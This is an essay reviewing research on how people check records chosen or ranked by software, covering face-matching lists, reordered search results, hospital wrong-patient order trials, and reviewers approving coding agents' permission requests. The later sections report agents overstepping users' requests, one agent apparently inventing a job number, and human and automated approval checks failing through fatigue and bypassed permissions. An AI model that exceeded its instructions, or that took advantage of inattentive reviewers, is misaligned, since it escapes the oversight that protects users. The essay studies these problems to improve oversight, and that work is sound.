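In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) studied much longer lists, based on a system that the Italian police use. They gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, ordered from most to least similar. Some participants saw a similarity percentage beside each face, some saw the percentages but were told to ignore them, and some saw no percentages. The faces appeared in one of three layouts. The table shows how often participants picked someone when the right person was not in the list.

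| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Overall, the percentages had no significant effect on these mistakes (p = .26). They seem to have caused more mistakes when people saw one face at a time, and the instruction to ignore them didn't help. But each cell of the table represents only 20 people with five lists each, and the test of whether the effect depended on the layout was not significant (p = .080). All the lists were in ranked order, so the experiment tested only what a percentage adds to a ranking that people can already see.

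The grid led to fewer mistakes on these lists than showing four faces at a time, perhaps because it let people see how many similar faces there were. Participants could also open any candidate beside the target face, and those who did this more often were slightly less accurate. People who were struggling may have opened more comparisons, so the comparisons didn't necessarily cause the errors. The task was also partly a memory test, since participants first studied the target face for five seconds and could see it again only by opening a comparison.

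### What people believe about the software

A displayed percentage may matter more when it tells people how reliable the whole system is. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people, most of them in Germany, decide whether pairs of photos showed the same person. For three quarters of the pairs, participants saw a prediction from face recognition software. The researchers said the software was 95% accurate for some of these pairs and 70% accurate for others, and gave no figure for the rest. The predictions all came from the same program, which was right about 93% of the time.

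The predictions improved people's overall accuracy, but the relevant result for approving an agent's choices is their accuracy when the prediction was wrong. The researchers' statistical model implies that, in those cases, a typical participant judging a typical pair was right about 73% of the time if told the software was 95% accurate, about 79% if told it was 70% accurate, and about 80% if given no figure. When the prediction was right, people were correct about 94% or 95% of the time in all three conditions.

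So a claim of high accuracy lowered the catch rate by six or seven percentage points and brought almost no benefit. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because each participant saw only three or four wrong predictions at each stated accuracy. The result is still a reason to hesitate before printing "95% accurate" above an approval button, even if the figure is true.

People also learn from experience that software is usually right. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round with accurate software predictions and received feedback on their own answers. They then relied on the predictions more and made more errors when the software was wrong. An agent that chooses the right supplier 97% of the time gives its reviewers similar long runs of correct choices. Fysh and Bindemann also found that predictions influenced people who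 were told to ignore them.

Labeling a pair "match" or "mismatch" may bias people more than showing a similarity rating does. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies that compared the two. People were about equally accurate with either, but in one study the labels biased their answers more. That counts against displays such as the green check mark and the word "IDENT" in Maine's fingerprint software.

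Reviewers may not notice how much they depend on the software. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged pairs of faces less accurately when the faces wore masks, and the algorithm's decision influenced them more, yet they remained just as confident. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to tell whether they are checking independently.

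### Reordered web search results

Researchers can test the effect of rank more directly with web searches, because they can secretly change the order of the results. For *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) tracked students' eyes and clicks as they used Google to answer ten questions. One group saw the normal results, a second saw the top two swapped and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links had less relevant summaries. Students who saw worse rankings looked at the page more carefully but were still less successful at finding answers.

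*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives detailed figures. Largely the same team used the same design and probably the same data, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. The team recruited 22 students for the reordering experiment and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and leaves out searches in which the student clicked both or neither of the top two results.

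| More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students picked the first result in 94% of these choices when it was better, and still picked it in 62% when the second was better. They responded to relevance, but often not enough to overcome the order. The numbers are small, and the same few students made many of the clicks. The judges also disagreed in about one comparison in six, so some students who seemed to choose the worse result may have had good reasons.

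Reversing the order of all ten results moved the average click from position 2.66 to position 4.03. If the students had ignored position and kept choosing the same pages, the average would have moved to about 8.3 (11 minus 2.66). They went some way down the page to find better results, but usually not far enough.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018) repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Students looked at a normal page for an average of 16.5 seconds and a reversed one for 37.6 seconds, so they didn't just click whatever came first.

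Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that relevance affected clicks more than position did, contrary to Pan and colleagues. They suggest this may be because many of their students were studying library and information science, or because people had become better at searching in the intervening decade. Another possible reason is a change in method, as the students rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task. The researchers see this as an improvement, but a student who had just found the answer on a page would naturally rate that page as relevant. This could make relevance look more important than it was when the student clicked.

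Position had a large effect, even if relevance mattered more. When the same result moved from the top to the bottom, its share of first clicks fell by 30 percentage points. That figure could easily be too high or too low, because each group had only about eight students, but it is far larger than the gap of about two points in the fingerprint examiners' misses.

### Text and images

The experiments don't establish that people follow rank more when they read text than when they examine images, because the tasks differed in other ways that could explain the gap. The fingerprint examiners had to judge every candidate, while the web searchers could stop whenever they liked. Only one finger left the mark, although several web pages may answer the same question. Someone who clicks on a bad search result can go back after a few seconds, so checking every result would waste time.

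The face studies don't settle the question either. White and colleagues randomised the positions and gave no ranking, Stewart and Kukucka tied each position to a score, and Naser and colleagues kept every list in ranked order.

A supplier list has only one right answer, like a fingerprint search, but it consists of text, and a busy reviewer can stop at the first record that looks right, as in a web search. The freedom to stop probably matters more than whether the candidates are words or pictures. If so, a clerk who can approve the top Northgate without opening the other two will behave more like the web searchers than the fingerprint examiners. To test this, a company could shuffle the same supplier lists and require only some reviewers to give a verdict on every record.

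### Using rank as evidence

Preferring the top result can be reasonable. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) distinguishes between clicking on it to save effort and clicking on it because a high rank suggests that it can be trusted. The second reason is sensible if the ranking is usually good. The students in the reordering experiments knew from experience that Google's first result was usually the best, and nobody had told them that the researchers had changed the order.

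Eye tracking helps to separate the two. In the first phase of Joachims and colleagues' study, which used Google's normal order, students had looked at the second result before 57% of their clicks on the top one. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the equipment missed some glances. In many of the remaining cases, the students must have accepted the top result without comparing it with the second. Students who looked at both and still chose the first may have been using its rank as evidence.

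An agent's ranking of suppliers is good evidence of which one is right. Suppose the agent chooses the right supplier for 97% of invoices, and the reviewer compares the address on each invoice with the one on file. The addresses differ for 5% of the right suppliers, because some have moved, and for 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 invoices, the addresses will differ for about 49 right choices and 15 wrong ones, so the agent's choice is right about 76% of the time even when the addresses differ. A reviewer who ignored the agent's track record and treated the three Northgates as equally likely would put the chance that the agent is right at about 5%, and would reject many genuine suppliers.

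But a reviewer who reasons correctly from the ranking can still approve payments that should be stopped. At 76%, the supplier is probably the right one. On a $2,000 invoice, though, a 24% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of about $118, far more than the cost of a phone call to the supplier. To decide whether the remaining doubt is worth resolving, the reviewer has to compare the expected loss with the cost of checking, just as the agent did when it sent the invoice to a person.

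A reviewer who never compares the addresses can't make that judgment. The agent's 97% already includes the evidence that ranked the record first, so approving the record because of its rank counts that evidence twice. Stewart and Kukucka raise a similar concern about courts. If a suspect's criminal record influences an examiner's identification, a jury that hears about both may treat them as separate evidence. In the supplier case, the company pays for a review that only repeats the agent's choice, and every wrong payment still goes out.

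## Hospital trials of checks against choosing the wrong patient

When a doctor orders a drug or a scan on a computer, the order goes to whichever patient's record is open. If the wrong record is open, the order goes to the wrong patient, which can injure someone. Hospitals have tested several ways to make clinicians (doctors and other staff who place orders) check that they have chosen the right record before acting on it. Some of these tests were randomised trials that followed thousands of clinicians through their ordinary work.

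### How orders reach the wrong patient

*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's record for the mother's, which had almost the same name.

Interviews with clinicians shortly after they had placed orders for the wrong patient suggested that 80.6% of these mistakes followed an interruption, according to *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). Typically, a clinician who is about to order something for one patient opens another patient's record to answer a colleague's question, then places the order without switching back. Only 10.6% of the mistakes came from clicking on the name next to the right one in a list, which hospitals once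 thought caused most wrong-patient orders.

These clinicians knew whom they were treating and could have told the two records apart if they had looked, but similar records still make mistakes more likely. *Risk of wrong patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* (2019) found 66.0 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 for twins and other multiples in intensive care, compared with 41.7 for babies born singly. The hospitals already gave newborns distinctive temporary names, but twins' names might differ by only one character, as in "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl".

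Mistakes are also more common in busy places. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) reviewed 15 American studies in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* and found about 32 to 61 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 in general, but 142 to 202 in emergency departments.

### The retract-and-reorder measure

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report their own mistakes, and they reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital per year. Jason Adelman, a doctor and patient-safety researcher, developed a measure that finds these orders in the ordering system's logs. It counts an order if the clinician cancels it within 10 minutes and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

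Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Some of the rest were coincidences, such as a clinician cancelling a duplicate order and then ordering the same thing for the next patient. They used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That was 58 in every 100,000 orders, and about one clinician in six placed at least one, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

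The measure counts only mistakes that the clinician notices and corrects quickly. It doesn't count orders that a pharmacist or nurse stops, that the clinician notices after an hour, or that nobody notices before the patient receives the drug. Spector and colleagues argue that near misses are still worth studying because they have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common.

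The measure counts only the wrong-patient orders that clinicians quickly correct, so the count can fall either because they place fewer wrong orders or because they correct a smaller share of them. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong orders and quickly correct 80. If a check prevented 40 of the 100 and clinicians still corrected 80% of the rest, the count would fall to 48 and the number left uncorrected would fall from 20 to 12. If the check prevented none but made clinicians less watchful afterwards, so that they corrected only 48, the count would also fall to 48, but the number left uncorrected would rise to 52.

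The count of self-caught errors can also rise when safety improves. Lambert (2022) planned to test alerts about what a drug is meant to treat, and expected them to raise the count by about 25%, from 158 to 196 per 100,000 orders, because clinicians would notice more of their mistakes.

### A click or the patient's initials

In the main part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. A session is a series of orders that a clinician places for one patient.

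The first group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click to confirm the patient's identity. The second group couldn't open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, sex and age. The third group had no extra check.

| Check | Change in odds of a retract-and-reorder event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
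| Re-enter details | 40% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

For every 100 of these mistakes that clinicians made with no check, they made about 84 with the click and 60 with re-entry over the same number of sessions. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the advantage of re-entry over the click is unlikely to be due to chance.

The likely explanation is that a clinician can click without reading, but has to think of a particular patient to type that patient's initials and age. Someone who has Mrs Jones in mind while Mr Patel's record is open will type Mrs Jones's details and be stopped. This works only if they type from memory, because details copied from the top of the screen will always match the open record.

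Re-entry also took an extra 6.6 seconds per session, and the pause itself may have helped. A later study of five emergency departments in New York tested a pause without typing, in which clinicians had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The reduction was larger than with the plain click, but the study compared periods before and after the pause was introduced, so other changes in the departments could have contributed.

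The pause took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each mistake it prevented, and clinicians would have caught many of those mistakes themselves within minutes. If errors that reach a patient are 100 times rarer and the pause reduces them by the same proportion, preventing one takes about 150 hours. A hospital might still spend that much time to prevent an error with a drug that could kill a patient it wasn't meant for, but probably not to prevent one with a routine blood test.

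In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016) tested a step at a Bronx hospital that required clinicians to re-enter the patient's initials and year of birth. Near-miss orders fell by 35% over eight weeks. The step initially added 6.2 seconds to each session, but clinicians who were more familiar with it took 4.0 seconds. Some said that entering the details made them realise they had the wrong patient before the software flagged it. This anecdotal evidence supports the idea that recall matters.

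Faster typing could mean that clinicians had become more efficient or that they had stopped thinking about the answer. Eight weeks is too short to tell, and the 2013 trial lasted only about half a year. Salmasian and other researchers who later studied patient photographs cite the New York pause as a check that became less effective over time. A company that adds a confirmation step should therefore measure its effect again after reviewers have used it for a year.

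### One open record or four

Preventing clinicians from having several records open at once might reduce mistakes if many of them happen when clinicians switch between records. In 2016, US government guidance recommended a limit of one open record at a time, based mainly on expert opinion.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger trial of the idea. The trial randomly limited 1,669 clinicians to one open record at a time and let another 1,687 open up to four. Over about 18 months, the clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in 4.5 million sessions. The table shows how many sessions per 100,000 included a wrong-patient order.

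| Setting | Limited to one record | Up to four records | Sessions in the four-record group with only one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no significant difference overall (p = .60) or in any setting. The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from a 10% reduction in the odds of a mistake to a 20% increase.

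The main weakness of the trial is that clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open, so the two groups often worked the same way. The emergency departments offer a better test, because clinicians there had several records open in about two thirds of sessions. The limit had no apparent effect there either, with a confidence interval from 17% lower odds to 20% higher. If the sessions were otherwise alike, that interval implies that having several records open raises the odds of a mistake by about 30% at most.

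Within the four-record group, clinicians made more mistakes when they had more records open, but most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for where the clinicians worked. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, Adelman suggests that having many records open is mainly a sign of a busy workplace, and that the mistakes are caused by interruptions and heavy workloads, which closing the extra records wouldn't remove.

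Later studies of limiting the number of open records also found no benefit. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between limiting the number of open records* (2021) summarises one in which the limit didn't significantly reduce mistakes among clinicians treating critically ill patients remotely. The limit also created new risks. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. The updated American guidance no longer recommends the limit.

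The trial's error rates varied by setting, so the time needed to prevent one mistake would vary too. If re-entry took 6.6 seconds per session and prevented 40% of mistakes in every setting, preventing one mistake at the four-record group's error rates would take about 2.5 hours of clinicians' time on inpatient wards, 2.8 hours in emergency departments and 56 hours in outpatient clinics. A hospital that required re-entry everywhere would spend much of the time in outpatient clinics, where mistakes are rarest.

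### Photographs and distinctive names

A more distinctive record can help clinicians notice a mistake without adding a step. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues studied a Boston emergency department that began photographing patients at registration and showing the photo at the top of the record (*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, 2020). The rate of retract-and-reorder events was 133 per 100,000 for the 596,346 orders placed with a photo on display and 186 per 100,000 for the about 1.96 million placed without one.

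The odds of a wrong-patient error were 28% lower when the patient had a photo. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, the reduction was 43%. The adjusted figure was larger because the sickest patients were less likely to have a photo, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with them. The equipment cost less than $1,600.

Nobody randomly chose which patients would have photos, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. Salmasian and colleagues argue that the photos were responsible, partly because the overall error rate began to fall when the hospital started its campaign to take more of them. During the campaign, the share of orders placed with a photo on display rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If a photo prevents 53 events per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1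 per 100,000 each month. But the paper reports a fall of only 0.189, about a sixth of that. Unless the units are misprinted or something else was pushing errors up, the photos may have had a much smaller effect than the comparison suggests.

*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that the odds of a mistake in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when patient photos were used, but that study wasn't randomised either.

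Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians using one of two record systems saw no photo, a photo in a banner at the top of the screen, a photo in a pop-up that asked them to verify the patient, or both. The trial ran from November 2021 to October 2023, with an enrolment of 10,426 at three sites, according to the registration details on Syfrah (2018).

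*Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, reports that all three photo displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, but doesn't give the size of the reduction. The banner worked about as well as the pop-up, and adding the pop-up to the banner brought only a small further improvement, which wasn't statistically significant. Adelman, who led the trial, concluded that the pop-up probably wasn't worth the extra interruption.

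Photos may work here because clinicians have often just seen the patient, and people are good at recognising familiar faces. The passport staff in White and colleagues' study did badly at matching photos of strangers. In a simulation that Weatherford and colleagues cite, people using records with photos noticed they had the wrong patient sooner than people using records without photos.

Hospitals can also make names more distinctive. Many used to register every newborn girl with the surname Jackson as "Babygirl Jackson". Adelman's team tried adding the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", in a 50-bed intensive care unit. The odds of a near-miss order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University, although this was another before-and-after comparison. A trial of pictographs in newborns' records is under way and should finish in 2028, according to PlainTrial.

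### Checking a record that an agent chose

The clinicians in these trials had chosen the records themselves and usually knew which patient they meant. A person approving an agent's payment may have no supplier in mind until the agent names one. If the approval screen asks them to type the supplier's initials, they can copy "NSI" from the agent's choice, Northgate Supply Inc., and pass the check even if the invoice came from Northgate Supply of Ohio.

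To make re-entry useful, the company could ask the reviewer to type the last four digits of the bank account on the invoice before showing them the agent's choice. The software would then compare those digits with the chosen record, so the check would use information that doesn't depend on the agent. But if the software can read the account number reliably, it can make the comparison without a person.

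Hospitals use a similar check when staff scan a patient's wristband to compare its code with the open record. Weatherford and colleagues cite a study in which blood samples labelled for the wrong patient were less than a third as common at sites that used electronic identification. But staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, and the software accepts it. A reviewer who copies a bank account number from the supplier record instead of the invoice would defeat the payment check in the same way.

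Photographs are harder to adapt than distinctive names, because most reviewers have no memory of a supplier that a picture could trigger. An approval screen could highlight "of Ohio", or show a short account number beside each Northgate, so that a reviewer with the invoice open can spot a mismatch.

The null result for open records is a reason to doubt that showing one approval request at a time would be enough. After an interruption, a reviewer might still approve a payment while thinking about a different invoice. Reviewers may also work around an interface that is too restrictive, as the clinicians did.

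An extra step could take far less reviewing time per mistake prevented when it checks an agent's choices, because agents may make many more mistakes than clinicians. Clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, while the agent in the Northgate example is wrong 3% of the time. If a step that takes 6.6 seconds stopped 40% of those mistakes, it would prevent one wrong payment for about every nine minutes of reviewers' time. But the hospital trials don't show that it would, because the 40% was a reduction in clinicians' own slips, most of them caused by interruptions, and no machine had recommended the wrong record. A reviewer who trusts the agent might enter every detail correctly and still approve the wrong supplier.

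A company could adapt the retract-and-reorder measure by counting payments that someone reverses and then sends to a different supplier. The time limit would need to be longer than 10 minutes, since the company may discover a mistake only when the right supplier asks for its money. The count would leave out wrong payments that nobody notices, so the company would also need to plant errors deliberately to estimate how often its reviewers catch them.

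## How people review AI suggestions and agents' requests for approval

A person who approves an agent's action can accept its choice with one click. Programmers get the most practice at this because coding agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. One company that sells a coding agent has tested more than a thousand people on reviewing these requests.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

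The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask most users for approval as it worked. In August 2026, the company made an automated check, auto mode, the default on most of its subscription plans. A language model compares each risky action with the user's request, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human reviewers.

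A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on real projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

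| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and auto mode's was 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on their rate is only about two percentage points.

Adding a human reviewer after auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, 943 compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the ones it allowed.

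Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

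A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment. A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that the testers and auto mode each refused, which Anthropic doesn't give. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides the nearest evidence, from tests of an earlier version on other data. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be as low as 9% or as high as 30%. The low rate of wrong blocks suggests that auto mode probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

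Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The projects were also artificial. People have little reason to care about a command that would wipe a throwaway test environment, so programmers guarding their own work might well do better than 13.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

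The result is harder still to apply to record choices. A dangerous command often looks dangerous, but "pay Northgate Supply Inc." looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the reviewer has to compare it with the invoice. The automated check would also have trouble. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this because the user never named that job. But it doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it can't determine whether the agent found the job's number or made it up. With the Northgate invoice, a check like this might detect that nobody had named a supplier, but it couldn't determine which of the three was right.

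In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

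### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. Many probably do, but an approval rate can't prove it.

If an agent chooses the wrong supplier for 30 of 1,000 invoices like Northgate's, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 invoices at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the wrong payments. Since most of a coding agent's commands are routine, even a careful programmer might approve more than 97% of them. The planted command in the 1,053-tester experiment is much better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, because the researchers knew the right answer.

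The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals more than halved, which could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had improved.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so these users evidently don't approve everything. But someone may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. A single command leaves less room for such preferences.

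*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different approval requests show. It ranks a raw command on a single line among the least informative, and plans and side-by-side views of file changes as the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

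Approval rates also leave out the requests that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and that an agent shouldn't treat it as permission to make the same decision alone later. A payments product would make that mistake if it stopped asking about Northgate after people had approved ten requests without checking them.

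### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how Claude Code users' habits differ with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

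Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also calls the picture more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything". However, people who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more trusting from the start.

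Stepping in works when the user can see a mistake as it happens and undo it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible. A wrong payment, by contrast, takes one step and may be impossible to cancel.

### Tests in which bad requests were common

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had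 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set.

| Test | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, evidence organised for the reviewer | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tests differed in many ways, so the table doesn't show that rarity caused the difference. But the pattern fits laboratory work on photo identification, in which people became worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches were rare. Participants in the two smaller tests also worked for only a few minutes and knew that their job was to approve or refuse. A clerk who sees three wrong suppliers in every hundred invoices, day after day, is more like Anthropic's testers.

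Some of the approvals in Yan's study weren't really mistakes. Of the people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Only 35% let the assistant read private messages.

For a second group in the same study, a language model let eight harmless actions through, so participants reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They stopped 53.9% of those seven, slightly fewer than the group that reviewed every action, although the difference could be chance. Filtering out safe requests therefore had no visible benefit for attention over 18 actions, but it might have one over a whole working day.

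Yan's third group began by writing rules. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of the requests. They stopped only 40% of the actions that went too far. When they saw a request for such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken care of safety. The comparison isn't fully random, though, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

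### Evidence and explanations

Hossain and colleagues examined what an approval screen should show. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only those two things can't detect the problem.

Participants used one of four screens.

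| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

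Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but each screen had only 20 users, and the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranges from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Neither of those two screens worked especially well when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

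Better screens also made people refuse more good requests. If the same rates held for 1,000 Northgate invoices of $2,000 each, moving from the first screen to the last would stop about nine more wrong payments, saving roughly $4,600, but would hold up about 57 more genuine ones. Leaving aside the extra reading time, the change would save money if each genuine payment refused cost less than about $80. Those rates come from a test in which half the requests were bad, so a real payments team would probably stop fewer wrong payments and refuse fewer genuine ones.

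Showing a reviewer the evidence is different from having the agent argue for its choice. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on AI when it explained its answers, unless the explanations made the answers easier to check. They also cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but gave them false confidence.

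Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that evidence against a recommendation made people think about it for longer in some studies but only added to their workload in another. They suggest that explanations of how a model works help more when people can't check its prediction against the source themselves.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its automated check. The company removes the agent's own messages from the check's input so that they can't influence the decision to approve a request. When it left in those messages and the results of the agent's searches, the check was worse at spotting actions that went too far. In a payment request, "I chose Northgate Supply Inc. because the name is an exact match" is the agent's argument, while the account number on the invoice, shown beside the one on file, is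 evidence a clerk can check in seconds.

### The effort of disagreeing

Rejecting an agent's choice often takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer then has to find the right record. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's suggestions, but the researchers had written them. Only half of the participants had to type in the right figure when they marked one as wrong.

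People who had to supply the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Whether the extra step does harm therefore depends on which mistake is worse. For the $2,000 Northgate invoice, approving a wrong supplier costs $500 and rejecting a right one might lead to a phone call, so a step that shifts people towards approval isn't worth adding. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

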